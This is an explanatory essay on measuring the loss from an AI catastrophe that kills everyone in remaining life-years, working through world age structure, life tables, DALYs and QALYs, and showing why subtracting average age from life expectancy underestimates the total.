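# Converting AI catastrophe deaths into remaining life-years using the world's age structure

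## Why count life-years as well as deaths

A life-year is one year of one person's life. Public health agencies report life-years alongside deaths because people die at very different ages, and a death toll alone doesn't measure how much longer they would have lived. Demographers and health economists routinely use standard methods to convert deaths from diseases and accidents into life-years.

The same methods work for a catastrophe that kills everyone. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard that outcome as almost certain if anyone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) presents their view alongside a milder one, that it would be irresponsible to accept even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation. The death toll would be the number of people alive, about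 8.3 billion in 2026, up from the 8.2 billion that the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives for 2024. That count does not measure how much life those people would lose.

At current death rates, people alive today have about 45 years left on average, or around 370 billion life-years altogether. The total is the number of people at each age multiplied by the remaining life expectancy at that age, summed over all ages. In *The coming acceleration of global population ageing*, Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov (2008) call the average per person the "population average remaining years of life" and put it at 43.8 years for the world in 2000.

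The same events can rank differently by deaths than by life-years lost. According to GeoRank, a data site that republishes the UN's figures, a one-year-old in 2026 has 74.7 years left on average and a 90-year-old has 4.5. Each counts as one death in a death toll, although the child's death means a loss of more than 16 times as many life-years.

The choice of unit also changes how AI risk compares with other uses of the same money. Suppose a donor can fund bed nets against malaria, which kills mainly young children; hospital care for people of about 80; or work that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. Cutting the chance that everyone dies by one in a million saves 8,300 lives in expectation (8.3 billion divided by a million). If the bed nets and the hospital care would also save 8,300 lives each, all three options prevent the same number of deaths. But the AI work saves about 370,000 life-years,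 the bed nets save about 620,000 if every child is one year old, and the hospital care saves about 70,000, since an 80-year-old has 8.5 years left.

Counting life-years instead of deaths can improve another programme's standing relative to AI work by a factor of 1.7 at most, because no age group has more than about 75 years left on the world table. AI work gains tenfold against programmes for 90-year-olds. Most children who die of malaria live in Africa, where life expectancy at birth is 64.8 years against 73.8 for the world, so using a table for Africa would somewhat narrow the gap between AI work and bed nets.

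### Life tables and remaining life expectancy

All these ages and years come from a life table: a table of the chance of dying at each age, from which demographers calculate how many further years people of each age will live on average. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, explain the steps. The table begins with 100,000 imaginary births. Applying the chance of dying in the first year gives the number who reach age 1, applying the next year's chance to those survivors gives the number who reach age 2, and so on until nobody remains. Remaining life expectancy at age *x* is then

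*e*ₓ = *T*ₓ / *l*ₓ

where *l*ₓ is the number who reach age *x* and *T*ₓ is the total number of years that they live after it. Out of 100,000 American boys, 98,783 reach the age of 20, and between them they live another 5,668,761 years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a man of 20 an average of 57.4 more years.

This is a period life table, which applies one year's death rates to a whole lifetime. It assumes that a baby born in 2024 will have the same risk of dying at 80 as 80-year-olds had in 2024.

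Life expectancy at birth is remaining life expectancy at age 0. For the world in 2026 it is 73.8 years. At age 30, remaining life expectancy is 48.0 years, so the average 30-year-old can expect to die at 78, about four years later than the average newborn. The average is lower at birth because it includes the newborns who die before they reach 30, about 6 percent of the total in the world table.

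Some published life-expectancy tables give the years a person has left, while others give the age that person can expect to reach. The UN reports the years left. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy at birth* (2024) and GeoRank add the starting age, so a 65-year-old with 17 years left appears as 82. Multiplying the population by those larger numbers would count the years people have already lived as part of the loss.

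### Years of life lost, DALYs and QALYs

Years of life lost (YLL) is the number of deaths at each age multiplied by remaining life expectancy at that age, added up across all ages. One death at age 1 and one at age 90 make 74.7 + 4.5 = 79.2 years of life lost. Ten deaths at age 30 make 480. Gazzelloni, in *Methods and Calculations*, credits the term to Mary Dempsey, who introduced it in 1947 to measure the burden of tuberculosis. For most causes of death, the hard part is finding out how many people died at each age, but if a catastrophe kills everyone, that number is the population at that age.

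Ill health also harms people it does not kill. The disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, counts both this harm and early death. WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* defines one DALY as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health, and calculates a disease's total by adding the years of life lost to early death and the years of healthy life lost to disability. Our World in Data (2026) explains that this measure lets us compare drowning or measles, which kill people but cause little disability, with cataract, which blinds people without killing them. Suppose someone lives ten years with a condition that takes away half of full health, then dies five years earlier than the life table predicts. They lose 10 × 0.5 = 5 healthy years to the illness and 5 more to the early death, for a total of 10 DALYs.

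The quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) measures health that people have or gain. QALYs are years of life multiplied by a score for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state no better than being dead. Ten years at a score of 0.8 make 8 QALYs. YHEC's *Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs)* (2016) describes the DALY as an alternative to the QALY in cost-effectiveness analysis, and people often treat the two as interchangeable.

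DALYs and QALYs are not quite interchangeable for a sudden extinction. Nobody would survive with a disability, so the whole loss in DALYs would be years of life lost. The standard method counts each of those years in full because, as *The Global Burden of Disease concept* explains, it compares the actual situation with an ideal one in which everybody lives to a standard age in perfect health. Real people would have spent part of their remaining years ill, and a QALY count deducts for that. GeoRank gives WHO's estimate of healthy life expectancy at birth as 62.1 years, against a life expectancy of 73.8. At 60, people can expect about 22 more years, 14 of them healthy. The WHO and UN figures come from different tables, so these ratios are rough, but they suggest that the 370 billion life-years would shrink noticeably if restated as QALYs.

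Lewis, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, expects the adjustment for disability to be modest. It would halve the total only if the people who went on living had an average disability weight of 0.5, roughly what researchers assign to major depression or blindness.

*The Global Burden of Disease concept* also sets a standard life expectancy at birth of 80 years for men and 82.5 for women, well above what the world's population can expect at current death rates. A published DALY total for malaria that uses this standard is therefore larger than one based on the world life table, and it can't be compared directly with the 370 billion life-years.

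### Who needs the figure

How much precision matters here depends on whose lives one counts. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal perspective, which also considers all future generations that might exist. A near-termist estimate of the value of reducing a risk includes only people alive now or soon.

If we count future generations, the people alive today make up a tiny share of the total. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* supposes that about 10 billion people could go on living on Earth for the billion years that the planet has left. If each life lasts 100 years, that makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number that a catastrophe today would kill directly. Whether the average living person has 40 or 45 years left therefore hardly changes the total.

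In a near-termist estimate, the same difference changes the result proportionally. Raising the average from 40 years to 45 makes every dollar spent on reducing risk worth one-eighth more. Authors have started from quite different averages, such as 32.5 years for Lewis and 40 for Bostrom.

Lewis argues that the deaths of everyone alive would be an enormous harm whatever the value of creating new happy people, and that the size of this harm should be estimated before anyone dismisses it. Lewis made such an estimate because people often assume that reducing extinction risk matters only if creating new happy people is as good as benefiting existing ones. Many people doubt that it is as good, or think it has no value at all. If risk reduction does fairly well even when only living people count, readers who are undecided about future generations have more reason to support it than if its whole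 value depended on one view. The count of remaining years is therefore useful even to someone who leans towards counting future people too.

### What the count leaves out

A life-year count leaves out grief. When a child dies of malaria, the parents go on living with the loss, whereas a catastrophe that killed everybody quickly would leave nobody to mourn. Comparing the two in life-years alone therefore understates the harm of the child's death more than the harm of an average death in the catastrophe.

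Lost projects have the opposite effect. People care about things they expect to outlast them, such as their children's lives, a language or a half-finished piece of research. These can usually continue after an ordinary death, but extinction would end them all. Lewis allows for harms beyond the lost years and for goods that depend on humanity's survival, but does not quantify either.

A count of remaining life-years leaves out future people. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* asks whether it would be far worse if all of us died than if almost all of us did. By this count it would not, because if the final 1 percent of the population has a typical mix of ages, their deaths add about 1 percent to the loss. Anyone who thinks those last deaths matter far more than that must be counting something other than the years left to people now alive.

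Life-years are also open to philosophical doubt. They make most sense on the deprivation view, which holds that death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away the good life they would otherwise have had. The main rival view goes back to Epicurus, who argued that death cannot harm us because we no longer exist once we are dead. If Epicurus was right, the 370 billion life-years measure no harm to the victims, and extinction must be bad for some other reason, perhaps people's fear beforehand or the loss of future generations.

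Even on the deprivation view, life-years only approximate what a person loses by dying. The loss is whatever would have been good in the remaining years, but a life table gives only the number of those years. A year of severe pain counts the same as a year of good company. QALYs adjust for differences in health, but not for anything else that makes a year better or worse.

A plain count of years also makes the death of a newborn, who has 73.8 years left, much worse than the death of a 20-year-old, who has 57.3. Many people would consider the 20-year-old's death worse. Such a count gives the next year of an 85-year-old's life the same weight as a year of a child's. Supporters of the fair innings argument reject this because they think people have a stronger claim to a normal span of life than to years beyond it.

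## Calculating the average years left to everyone alive

The average years left is the total number of life-years that everyone has left, divided by the number of people:

average years left = Σ(*P*ₓ × *e*ₓ) / Σ*P*ₓ

Here *P*ₓ is the number of people aged *x*, *e*ₓ is their remaining life expectancy, and Σ means the sum over all ages. For example, three people aged 1, 30 and 90 have 74.7, 48.0 and 4.5 years left on the world life table for 2026. That adds up to 127.2 life-years, an average of 42.4 each.

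It is tempting to subtract the average age from life expectancy at birth instead, but this gives too low an answer.

### The world in 2026

Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* republishes the UN's projection of the number of people in each five-year age band on 1 July 2026. The UN's period life table for the same year gives remaining life expectancy at every age. People in the 30–34 band are about 32.5 years old on average, so their remaining life expectancy is roughly halfway between the figures for ages 32 and 33. The table below treats every band this way except the last, which uses the figure for age 100. The last two columns are original calculations, not UN figures.

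| Age | People (millions) | Years left per person | Life-years left (billions) | Share of all life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 642.4 | 73.60 | 47.3 | 12.7% |
| 5–9 | 667.6 | 69.15 | 46.2 | 12.4% |
| 10–14 | 689.3 | 64.35 | 44.4 | 11.9% |
| 15–19 | 666.3 | 59.60 | 39.7 | 10.7% |
| 20–24 | 629.0 | 54.95 | 34.6 | 9.3% |
| 25–29 | 605.4 | 50.35 | 30.5 | 8.2% |
| 30–34 | 595.5 | 45.75 | 27.2 | 7.3% |
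| 35–39 | 604.7 | 41.15 | 24.9 | 6.7% |
| 40–44 | 553.9 | 36.55 | 20.2 | 5.4% |
| 45–49 | 491.3 | 32.15 | 15.8 | 4.2% |
| 50–54 | 462.7 | 27.85 | 12.9 | 3.5% |
| 55–59 | 432.7 | 23.70 | 10.3 | 2.8% |
| 60–64 | 379.6 | 19.80 | 7.5 | 2.0% |
| 65–69 | 295.8 | 16.15 | 4.8 | 1.3% |
| 70–74 | 243.5 | 12.90 | 3.1 | 0.8% |
| 75–79 | 167.0 | 9.90 | 1.7 | 0.4% |
| 80–84 | 94.8 | 7.35 | 0.7 | 0.2% |
| 85–89 | 52.6 | 5.30 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
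| 90–94 | 20.7 | 3.75 | 0.08 | under 0.1% |
| 95–99 | 5.0 | 2.70 | 0.01 | under 0.1% |
| 100+ | 0.7 | 2.30 | 0.002 | under 0.1% |
| **All ages** | **8,300.7** | **44.8** | **372.0** | **100%** |

Everyone alive in 2026 therefore has about 372 billion life-years left in total, or 44.8 years each.

Calculating the sum separately for each sex is slightly more exact, because women live longer than men and outnumber them at older ages. Men and boys have 43.3 years left on average, and women and girls have 46.2. The total is 371.7 billion years, only 0.1 percent less than in the combined table.

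### How the years divide by age

Children under 15 make up 24 percent of the world's population and have 37 percent of its remaining life-years. People aged 65 and over make up nearly 11 percent of the population but have less than 3 percent of the remaining life-years. The 668 million children aged 5 to 9 together have more than four times as many years left as the 880 million people aged 65 and over.

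About half of the remaining years belong to people under 21, who are a third of the population. Most of the rest belong to working-age adults. People aged 15 to 64 are 65 percent of the population and have 60 percent of the remaining years.

This means that mistakes about the young affect the total much more than mistakes about the old. If the life table overstated the remaining years of every child under 15 by 10 percent, the total would be nearly 14 billion life-years too high. The same mistake for everyone aged 65 and over would add only about 1 billion.

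### Age bands, infants and the oldest people

The easiest mistake is to use remaining life expectancy at the start of each age band. Giving everyone aged 30–34 the 48.0 years that a person has left on their 30th birthday treats 34-year-olds as if they had just turned 30. Doing this for every band raises the average from 44.8 to 46.8 years and adds about 17 billion life-years to the total.

Using single years of age leaves a smaller version of the same problem. People who give their age as 30 are about 30 and a half on average. Using remaining life expectancy at exactly 30 for them, and doing the same at other ages, overstates the average by about 0.4 years.

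By comparison, the width of the bands matters little as long as each band uses its middle age. Ten-year bands give 371.4 billion life-years and an average of 44.7. The error becomes serious only with very wide bands. Suppose we use three bands, under 15, 15 to 64, and 65 and over, and take remaining life expectancy at 7.5, 40 and 75. The average drops to 43.2 years, and the total is more than 13 billion life-years too low. Most of the error comes from the middle group, whose average age is 37.7 rather than 40 because the world has more young adults than people near retirement.

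The table gives everyone under 5 the remaining life expectancy at age 2.5, which is 73.6 years. Remaining life expectancy rises from 73.8 years at birth to 74.7 at age 1, then falls with each birthday. Splitting the band into single years, and giving infants a value halfway between those for birth and age 1, changes the world total by less than 0.2 billion life-years.

The oldest age band, 100 and over, has no upper limit and therefore no midpoint. Using the life expectancy at exactly 100, which is 2.3 years, for everyone in the band slightly overstates the years left to those who are older. But the band contains only about 670,000 people, with about 1.5 million life-years between them. Even doubling those life-years would not noticeably change the world total.

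The last age band matters more when it starts at a younger age. Giving everyone in a "65 and over" band the 17.9 years that a 65-year-old has left overstates the total by 5 billion life-years. Doing the same with an "80 and over" band overstates it by only 0.4 billion.

### The UN's population and mortality data

The United Nations estimated the world's population up to 1 January 2024 and projected it from there. About half of the children aged 0–4 in July 2026 are therefore projected births, and they account for about 6 percent of the life-years in the table. If the UN projected 5 percent too many births, the total would be too high by about 1.2 billion life-years, or 0.3 percent.

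*How many children under 5 worldwide?* gives 644 million children under 5 and 2,008 million under 15 in 2025. The 2026 table has 642 million and 1,999 million. Both use the same edition of the UN's data, so the close match rules out a copying error in the youngest bands but is not independent evidence that the UN's numbers are right. Our World in Data's *Number of children under 5* (2024) gives July 2027 as the expected date of the next update.

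Death rates are harder to establish than population numbers in many countries. The United Nations had enough reliable data on deaths to estimate the rate at each age directly for 120 countries and territories. For the other 117, it used model life tables, which start from one or two known facts about a country, such as the share of children who die before age five, and fill in death rates at other ages from typical patterns.

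Those models use better data on child deaths than on adult deaths. The UN had data on child deaths from 2019 or later for 184 of the 236 countries and territories with at least 1,000 inhabitants. Data on adult deaths were sparser and more likely to be out of date, and a few countries had none.

This weakness affects the count of life-years more than one might expect. About 96 percent of newborns reach age 15 on the world table, so a child's remaining years depend mostly on adult death rates. Many countries in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable registers of births and deaths and have some of the world's youngest populations. If poor data led the UN to overstate the remaining life expectancy of the world's children by two years, the total would be 4 billion life-years too high, or about 1 percent.

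Even in countries with good registers, death records often list the wrong age for old people, which tends to make death rates at those ages look too low. The UN corrects for this and extends its life tables to age 130. Any error left has little effect on the world total because people aged 65 and over have so few of the remaining life-years.

### Earlier versions of the measure

In 1944 the demographer Liebmann Hersch introduced "potential years of life", the total number of years that people alive at a given time can still expect to live. In 1948, a year after Dempsey's work on tuberculosis, Mentha introduced the matching concept of potential years of life *lost* in a thesis on causes of death in Switzerland. Mentha's measure counts only people who died of a particular cause, but it gives the same total as Hersch's if everyone dies.

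In the 1970s, health researchers rediscovered the idea of counting lost years, but they often simplified it greatly. The indicator that Romeder and McWhinnie proposed for health planning in 1977 counted only years lost between ages 1 and 70. Under this kind of rule, a death at 60 counts as ten lost years and a death at 75 counts as none.

A fixed cut-off is easy to use because it needs no life table, and it suits a health service that wants to concentrate on early deaths. It works less well for measuring the loss of a whole population. Stopping the count at 70 for everyone alive in 2026 gives about 301 billion life-years, a fifth less than the full calculation, and counts no loss for the 584 million people who are 70 or older.

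### Why the average can fall while lives lengthen

Lutz and colleagues estimated that people alive in 2000 had an average of 43.8 years left, and forecast that this would fall to 42.8 by 2020 and 42.1 by 2030. According to Science News' *Getting Old, Faster and Faster*, they expected it to reach 41 by the end of the century. Yet in a companion report, *Global and Regional Population Ageing* (Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov, 2008), they assumed that people would live longer, with life expectancy at birth usually rising by two years per decade.

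The average years left can fall even while life expectancy rises, because the average also depends on how old people are. Longer lives add years at every age, but as a population ages, more of its members are at ages where few years remain. In the 2026 table, a child aged 5 to 9 has 53 more years left than a person aged 65 to 69. If one percent of the world's population moved from the younger group to the older one, the average would drop by about half a year.

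We can use the forecasts to estimate how much ageing and longer lives each change the average years left. Lutz and colleagues expected the average age of the world's population to rise from 29.7 in 2000 to 34.2 in 2025. On the 2026 life table, each extra year of age reduces a person's remaining life by about 0.9 years, so 4.5 years of ageing would lower the average years left by about 4. But they forecast a fall of only about 1.4 years over the same period, so longer lives must have offset the other 2.7 years or so.

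Those 2.7 years are only about half of the assumed five-year rise in life expectancy at birth. Part of such a rise comes from preventing deaths in infancy and childhood, which doesn't help people who are already adults. Older people also benefit only from lower death rates at the ages still ahead of them. Similarly, women's life expectancy is 5.2 years higher than men's at birth, but only 2.9 years higher at 65 and 1.4 years higher at 80.

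The average years left in a population can rise even as the population ages. Sanderson and Scherbov made this point in 2005 in *Average remaining lifetimes can increase as human populations age*, using data and forecasts for Germany, Japan and the United States. In the 2008 forecasts, North America was the only region where both average age and average years left rose. Science News reports that its average age would rise from 37 to nearly 50 by the end of the century, and its average years left from 43 to 48.

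The likely reason is that the two kinds of ageing have different causes. Falling birth rates make a population older by leaving it with fewer children, who have the most years left. Longer lives also make a population older, but they give its members more years ahead at each age. Lutz and colleagues assumed that North American women would keep having about two children each, so most of the region's ageing would come from longer lives. They assumed that births per woman would fall from 3.5 in 2000 to 1.5 in 2082 in South Asia, and from 5.6 to 1.8 in sub-Saharan Africa.

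The UN now expects the number of people under 20 to fall from a peak of 2,668 million in 2024 to 2,613 million by 2050 (*How many children under 5 worldwide?*). The number of children under 5 has already fallen, from 696 million in 2015 to 644 million in 2025. At about 74 remaining years per child, that drop of 52 million amounts to nearly 4 billion fewer life-years.

Because of these opposing effects, Lutz and colleagues argue that the years people have left can be a better guide to old age than the years they have lived. One of their measures is the share of people at ages where remaining life expectancy is 15 years or less, which was 7.4 percent worldwide in 2000. On the 2026 table, remaining life expectancy falls to 15 years at about age 69, and roughly 7.5 percent of people have reached that age. Over the same period, the share of people aged 60 or over rose from 10 percent to 15 percent.

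### Why the 2026 figure is higher than the 2008 forecast

A straight line between the forecasts of 42.8 years for 2020 and 42.1 for 2030 gives about 42.4 for 2026. The table above gives 44.8, which is 2.4 years more.

The forecasters projected an average age of 34.2 for 2025, almost exactly the 34.3 that the UN's age bands give for 2026. The gap must therefore come mainly from death rates, not from an overestimate of how old the population would become.

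The UN has raised its estimates of life expectancy considerably since 2008. Lutz and colleagues quote its figures at that time as 66.5 years for 2005–10, rising to 75.1 by 2045–50. On that path, life expectancy at birth would have reached about 70.4 in 2026, whereas the UN now gives 73.8. Much of the difference comes from a corrected starting point, as the UN now puts life expectancy in 2005–10 at about 69, roughly two and a half years above its earlier estimate. Lutz and colleagues made their own assumptions about mortality, but a rise of two years per decade from the same starting point would have given nearly the same figure for 2026.

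A difference of 3.4 years in life expectancy at birth is large enough to explain the 2.4-year gap. To test this, we can apply the UN's separate life tables for women and men to the same world population. Life expectancy at birth is 5.2 years higher on the women's table, and the average years left is 4.3 years higher. At that rate, 3.4 extra years at birth would add about 2.8 years to the average. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because some of the UN's revision may concern child deaths.

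The averages of 43.8 years for 2000 and 44.8 for 2026 come from different editions of the data, so the difference between them is not evidence that the average rose. A proper comparison would recalculate the 2000 figure with the UN's current estimates. A rough comparison suggests that the average has changed little. On current estimates, life expectancy at birth has risen by 7.4 years since 2000. If about half of that gain reached people already alive, as in the 2008 forecasts, it would have raised the average by about 4 years, and population ageing would have reduced it by about 4.

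The forecasters also expected a smaller population, predicting 7.8 billion people in 2025 with an 80 percent chance of between 7.4 and 8.2 billion. The UN now projects 8.3 billion for 2026. Someone in 2008 who used their forecasts for both population and average years left would have expected a total of about 333 billion life-years in 2026, which is 39 billion lower than the current total.

### Africa, Europe and Northern America

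Regional differences in average remaining years depend on both age and death rates, which often have opposite effects. According to Visic, the median age is 19.5 in Africa, 43.1 in Europe and 38.9 in Northern America. But life expectancy at birth is only 64.8 years in Africa, compared with about 80 in the other two regions.

A full calculation would need each region's life table and the number of people there at each age. A simpler method uses the remaining life expectancy at a region's average age. For the world, this gives 44.0 years, less than a year below the full result.

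Lutz and colleagues forecast average ages for 2025 that work out at about 24 for Africa, 44 for Europe and 40 for North America, after combining their smaller regions. In countries with life expectancies close to Africa's, a 30-year-old has about 41 years left. In countries closer to Europe and Northern America, the figure is about 51. Adjusting from age 30 to each region's average age gives these rough results:

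| Region | People in 2026 (millions) | Life expectancy at birth | Average years left (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,585 | 64.8 | 46 |
| Northern America | 390 | 80.1 | 42 |
| Europe | 743 | 79.9 | 39 |

On average, Africans have about seven more years left than Europeans, even though their life expectancy at birth is 15 years lower. Each result could be wrong by a year or two, but the gap is larger than that. With European death rates, the average African would have about 56 years left instead of 46.

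## Why life expectancy minus average age falls short

People often estimate the average years of life left by subtracting the population's average or median age from life expectancy at birth, as Lewis and Bostrom both do. With a life expectancy of about 74 and an average age of 34, this gives about 40 years. For the world in 2026, the estimate is about five years too low, which makes the total 44 billion life-years too low.

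Subtracting average age from life expectancy at birth underestimates the years remaining because people now alive have already survived the risks of their earlier years. A 65-year-old can expect to die at about 83, rather than at 74, the life expectancy at birth. Swanson and Tedrow (2016), in *On Equality and Inequality in Stationary Populations*, give the general rule that at any age between zero and the maximum lifespan, the years already lived plus the average years remaining exceed life expectancy at birth.

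In a population with people of every age, life expectancy minus average age gives the exact average remaining years only if everyone dies at the same age. If everyone died on their 74th birthday, a 34-year-old would have 40 years left and a 70-year-old would have 4. When some people die earlier than others, the survivors' expected age at death is above the average.

### A village where people die at 40 or 80

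In a hypothetical village, two babies are born every year. One will die at 40 and the other at 80, so life expectancy at birth is 60. After 80 years of this, the village has 120 people: 80 under the age of 40, and 40 between 40 and 80. The younger group is 20 years old on average and the older group is 60, so the village's average age is 33.3. The shortcut therefore gives 60 − 33.3 = 26.7 years left.

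We can check this by counting. The 80 younger villagers will die at 60 on average, so they have an average of 40 years left. The 40 older villagers will all die at 80 and have an average of 20 years left. Together they have 80 × 40 + 40 × 20 = 4,000 life-years left, or 33.3 per person. The shortcut gives only 3,200.

All the missing years belong to people over 40. They will live to 80, but the shortcut uses an average age at death of 60, which gives a 70-year-old minus 10 years to live. The shortcut is therefore 20 years too low for a third of the village, which lowers the average by 6.7 years.

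### Why years lived equal years left

On average, the villagers have lived 33.3 years and have 33.3 years left. These averages match in any population whose size and age structure stay constant and which people join only by birth and leave only by death. Demographers call this a stationary population.

To see why, suppose we visit the village again in 30 years. Everyone aged 30 or over then is already alive today, so they are exactly the people who now have at least 30 years left. The number of villagers at each age never changes, so 60 people will be 30 or older then, just as 60 are today. That means 60 of today's villagers have at least 30 years left. The same reasoning works for any number of years, so ages and remaining years have the same distribution and therefore the same average.

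James Vaupel named the result Carey's equality in *Life lived and left* (2009), which includes a proof. James Carey, an entomologist, found it while trying to work out the ages of wild fruit flies from how long they lived after capture. In *Ageing in the Wild, Residual Demography and Discovery of a Stationary Population Equality* (2024), Carey recalls noticing the equality in a small pencil-and-paper table. Out of 100 flies, 40 were in the youngest age group, and 30, 25 and 5 were in the next three. When Carey followed all 100 until they died, the numbers of deaths in the four successive periods were also 40, 30, 25 and 5.

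The French demographer Nicolas Brouard had found the same equality earlier. He asked students to prove it in a 1984 exam and described it in a 1986 article, but few people noticed. Separately, Kim and Aron showed in 1989 the narrower result that average age equals average remaining life expectancy in a stationary population. Goldstein (2009) proved this in a different way in *Life lived equals life left in stationary populations*.

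In a small population, years lived and years left match only when both are counted in whole years. Villavicencio and Riffe (2016), in *Symmetries between life lived and left in finite stationary populations*, give an example with 43 individuals, one of whom is exactly 7.85 years old, though nobody has exactly 7.85 years left. But the counts match when ages and remaining years are grouped by whole years. Nine individuals are less than a year old and nine have less than a year left, and the same holds for every group up to the oldest. This complication disappears with billions of people.

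### Why people now alive will outlive the average newborn

Half the babies in the village will live to 80, and the other half will die at 40. Those who live to 80 are alive for twice as many years, so on any given day there are twice as many of them. Two-thirds of the people alive at any moment will therefore live to 80.

*In a Stationary Population, the Average Lifespan of the Living...* (Wrigley-Field and Feehan, 2021) compares counting the living to asking children how many children are in their family. Six children answer for a family of six and only one answers for a family with one child, so the average answer is larger than the average family size. For the same reason, babies who die at one month old are almost absent from a count of the living, although their deaths lower life expectancy at birth considerably.

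To find the average lifespan of people now alive in a stationary population, we weight each lifespan by its own length. This gives

average lifespan of the living = *e*₀ + *σ*² / *e*₀

where *e*₀ is life expectancy at birth and *σ*² is the variance in age at death, meaning the average squared distance from *e*₀. In the village every death is 20 years away from the average of 60, so the variance is 20² = 400. Dividing by 60 gives 6.7, and the average lifespan of the living is 66.7 years. Half of that is the 33.3 years they have lived, and half is the 33.3 years they have left.

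The term *σ*² / *e*₀ is also the shortcut's error in a stationary population. The error is zero only when everyone dies at the same age, and it grows when ages at death vary more or life expectancy is lower.

Wrigley-Field and Feehan apply the formula to four model life tables. The last two columns of the table below are original calculations from their results.

| Model life table | Life expectancy at birth | Standard deviation of age at death | Average lifespan of the living | True average years left | Shortcut |
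|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far East Asian, male | 60 | 22.1 | 68.2 | 34.1 | 25.9 |
| South, female | 60 | 28.8 | 73.8 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| Latin American, female | 67 | 25.4 | 76.7 | 38.3 | 28.7 |
| North, male | 21 | 25.4 | 51.7 | 25.9 | −4.9 |

In the last row, life expectancy at birth is 21 and the average age of people alive is about 26, so the shortcut gives about −5 remaining years. These people actually have about 26 more years to live, on average.

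The first two rows show a less obvious problem. Both populations have a life expectancy of 60, but people in the second have nearly three more years left on average, while the shortcut gives them nearly three fewer. A wider spread in ages at death raises the average age of the living, which lowers the shortcut's estimate even though people have more years left on average.

The error is smaller where most people die in old age. In the model tables, it is 2.9 to 5.7 years at a life expectancy of 76, a recent value for American men, and 2.1 to 4.3 years at 81, a recent value for American women. At life expectancies of 95 or more, it is less than one year.

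### Why the world has more years left than lived

If the world's population were stationary, we could use its average age as the average years of life left, without needing life tables. For 2026, that would give 34.3 years, which is more than ten years too low.

The world's population has grown quickly, so it isn't stationary. Each generation was larger than the one before, which left more young people relative to old people than a constant number of births would produce. Carey and Rao (2025), in *Stationary Population Dynamics Reveal a Structural Typology of Global Aging*, compare the actual population in 2020 with the stationary one that the same death rates would eventually produce. People aged 65 and over made up 9.3 percent of the actual population, against 18.0 percent of the stationary one. People in the actual population had lived 32.7 years on average and had 44.2 left, whereas both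 averages would be 39.0 in the stationary population.

The village shows the same effect if births doubled 40 years ago, from one a year to two. There are still 80 people under 40, but only 20 older ones, because half as many babies were born before then. The average age falls to 28 and the average years left rises to 36. The shortcut gives 32, which is 4 years too low instead of 6.7.

The shortcut is somewhat less wrong for a young population. Life expectancy at birth was 72.0 years in Carey and Rao's figures for 2020, so the shortcut gives 39.3 years for the actual population, which is 4.9 too low. For the stationary population, it would be 6.0 years too low. The 39.3 happens to be close to the stationary population's true average of 39.0 remaining years, so anyone who checked it against the life table alone might wrongly conclude that the shortcut worked.

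People worldwide have, on average, more years left than they have lived, but the gap is shrinking as birth rates fall. Between 1970 and 2020, the average age of the world's population rose by 6.8 years, while the average years left rose by only 1.6. Carey and Rao find that people had, on average, lived more years than they had left in 9 countries in 2000, and that on UN projections this will be true of 73 countries in 2050 and 136 in 2100. Population ageing alone would increase the shortcut's error, because the shortcut is least accurate for old people. If deaths also become more concentrated at similar ages, that will reduce the error.

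### The shortcut applied to 2026

For 2026, the UN's figures give a life expectancy at birth of 73.8 years and an average age of 34.3. The median age, calculated from the same five-year age bands, is about 32.1. The table compares the shortcut, using either the average or the median age, with the full calculation.

| Method | Average years left | Error in years | Total life-years (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
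| Full calculation | 44.8 | – | 372 |
| Life expectancy at birth minus average age | 39.5 | 5.3 too low | 328 |
| Life expectancy at birth minus median age | 41.7 | 3.1 too low | 346 |
| Remaining life expectancy at the average age | 44.0 | 0.8 too low | 365 |

Subtracting the world's average age from life expectancy underestimates total remaining life-years by 12 percent, or 44 billion. Subtracting the median age underestimates the total by 7 percent. People aged 65 and over account for a quarter of the 44 billion shortfall. An 80-year-old, for example, has 8.5 years left on average, but subtracting 80 from life expectancy gives minus 6.2. Children under 15 account for only about 12 percent of the shortfall, although they outnumber people aged 65 and over by more than two to one.

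Subtracting the median age gives a closer estimate because the world's long tail of older people pulls the average age above the median, so subtracting the median cancels part of the error. This has nothing to do with survival. In a population whose median age was higher than its average age, using the median would make the error worse.

The last row shows the method used for the earlier regional estimates. It comes much closer because remaining life expectancy at age 34.3 accounts for the risks that a person of that age has already survived. The method would be exact if remaining life expectancy fell in a straight line with age. Goldstein explains why it works well despite the actual curve in *Historical Addendum to 'Life lived equals life left in stationary populations'*. In the life tables that the demographer Alfred Lotka examined, the curve bent one way at young ages and the other way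 at older ages, so the errors nearly cancelled.

Sanderson and Scherbov point out that remaining life expectancy at the median age is the median remaining life expectancy, because half the population is at ages with more years left and half at ages with fewer. For the world in 2026 this is about 46 years. Multiplying it by the population would slightly overstate the total remaining life-years, because the total requires the average, which is slightly lower.

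### When a few years matter

An error of 5.3 years matters when AI risk reduction is about as cost-effective as the alternative. Suppose a donor will pay up to $100 per life-year, and an AI safety project costs $110 per life-year by the shortcut. By the full calculation it costs about $97, which is within the donor's limit.

The shortfall also matters when AI work is compared with an option valued using a life table. In the earlier comparison, bed nets for one-year-olds saved about 1.7 times as many life-years as AI work that prevented the same number of deaths. If we used life expectancy minus average age for the AI work only, the ratio would rise to 1.9, but only because the two options were valued by different methods.

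The error matters much less when other inputs are very uncertain. Changing the probability of an AI catastrophe from 1 percent to 10 percent multiplies the expected loss by ten, whereas correcting the shortcut multiplies it by 1.13. But the shortcut always underestimates the loss. If a project looks worthwhile when the shortcut is used to estimate the life-years it would save, the full calculation makes the case for it stronger.

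## Choosing the life table: period, projected, national or ideal

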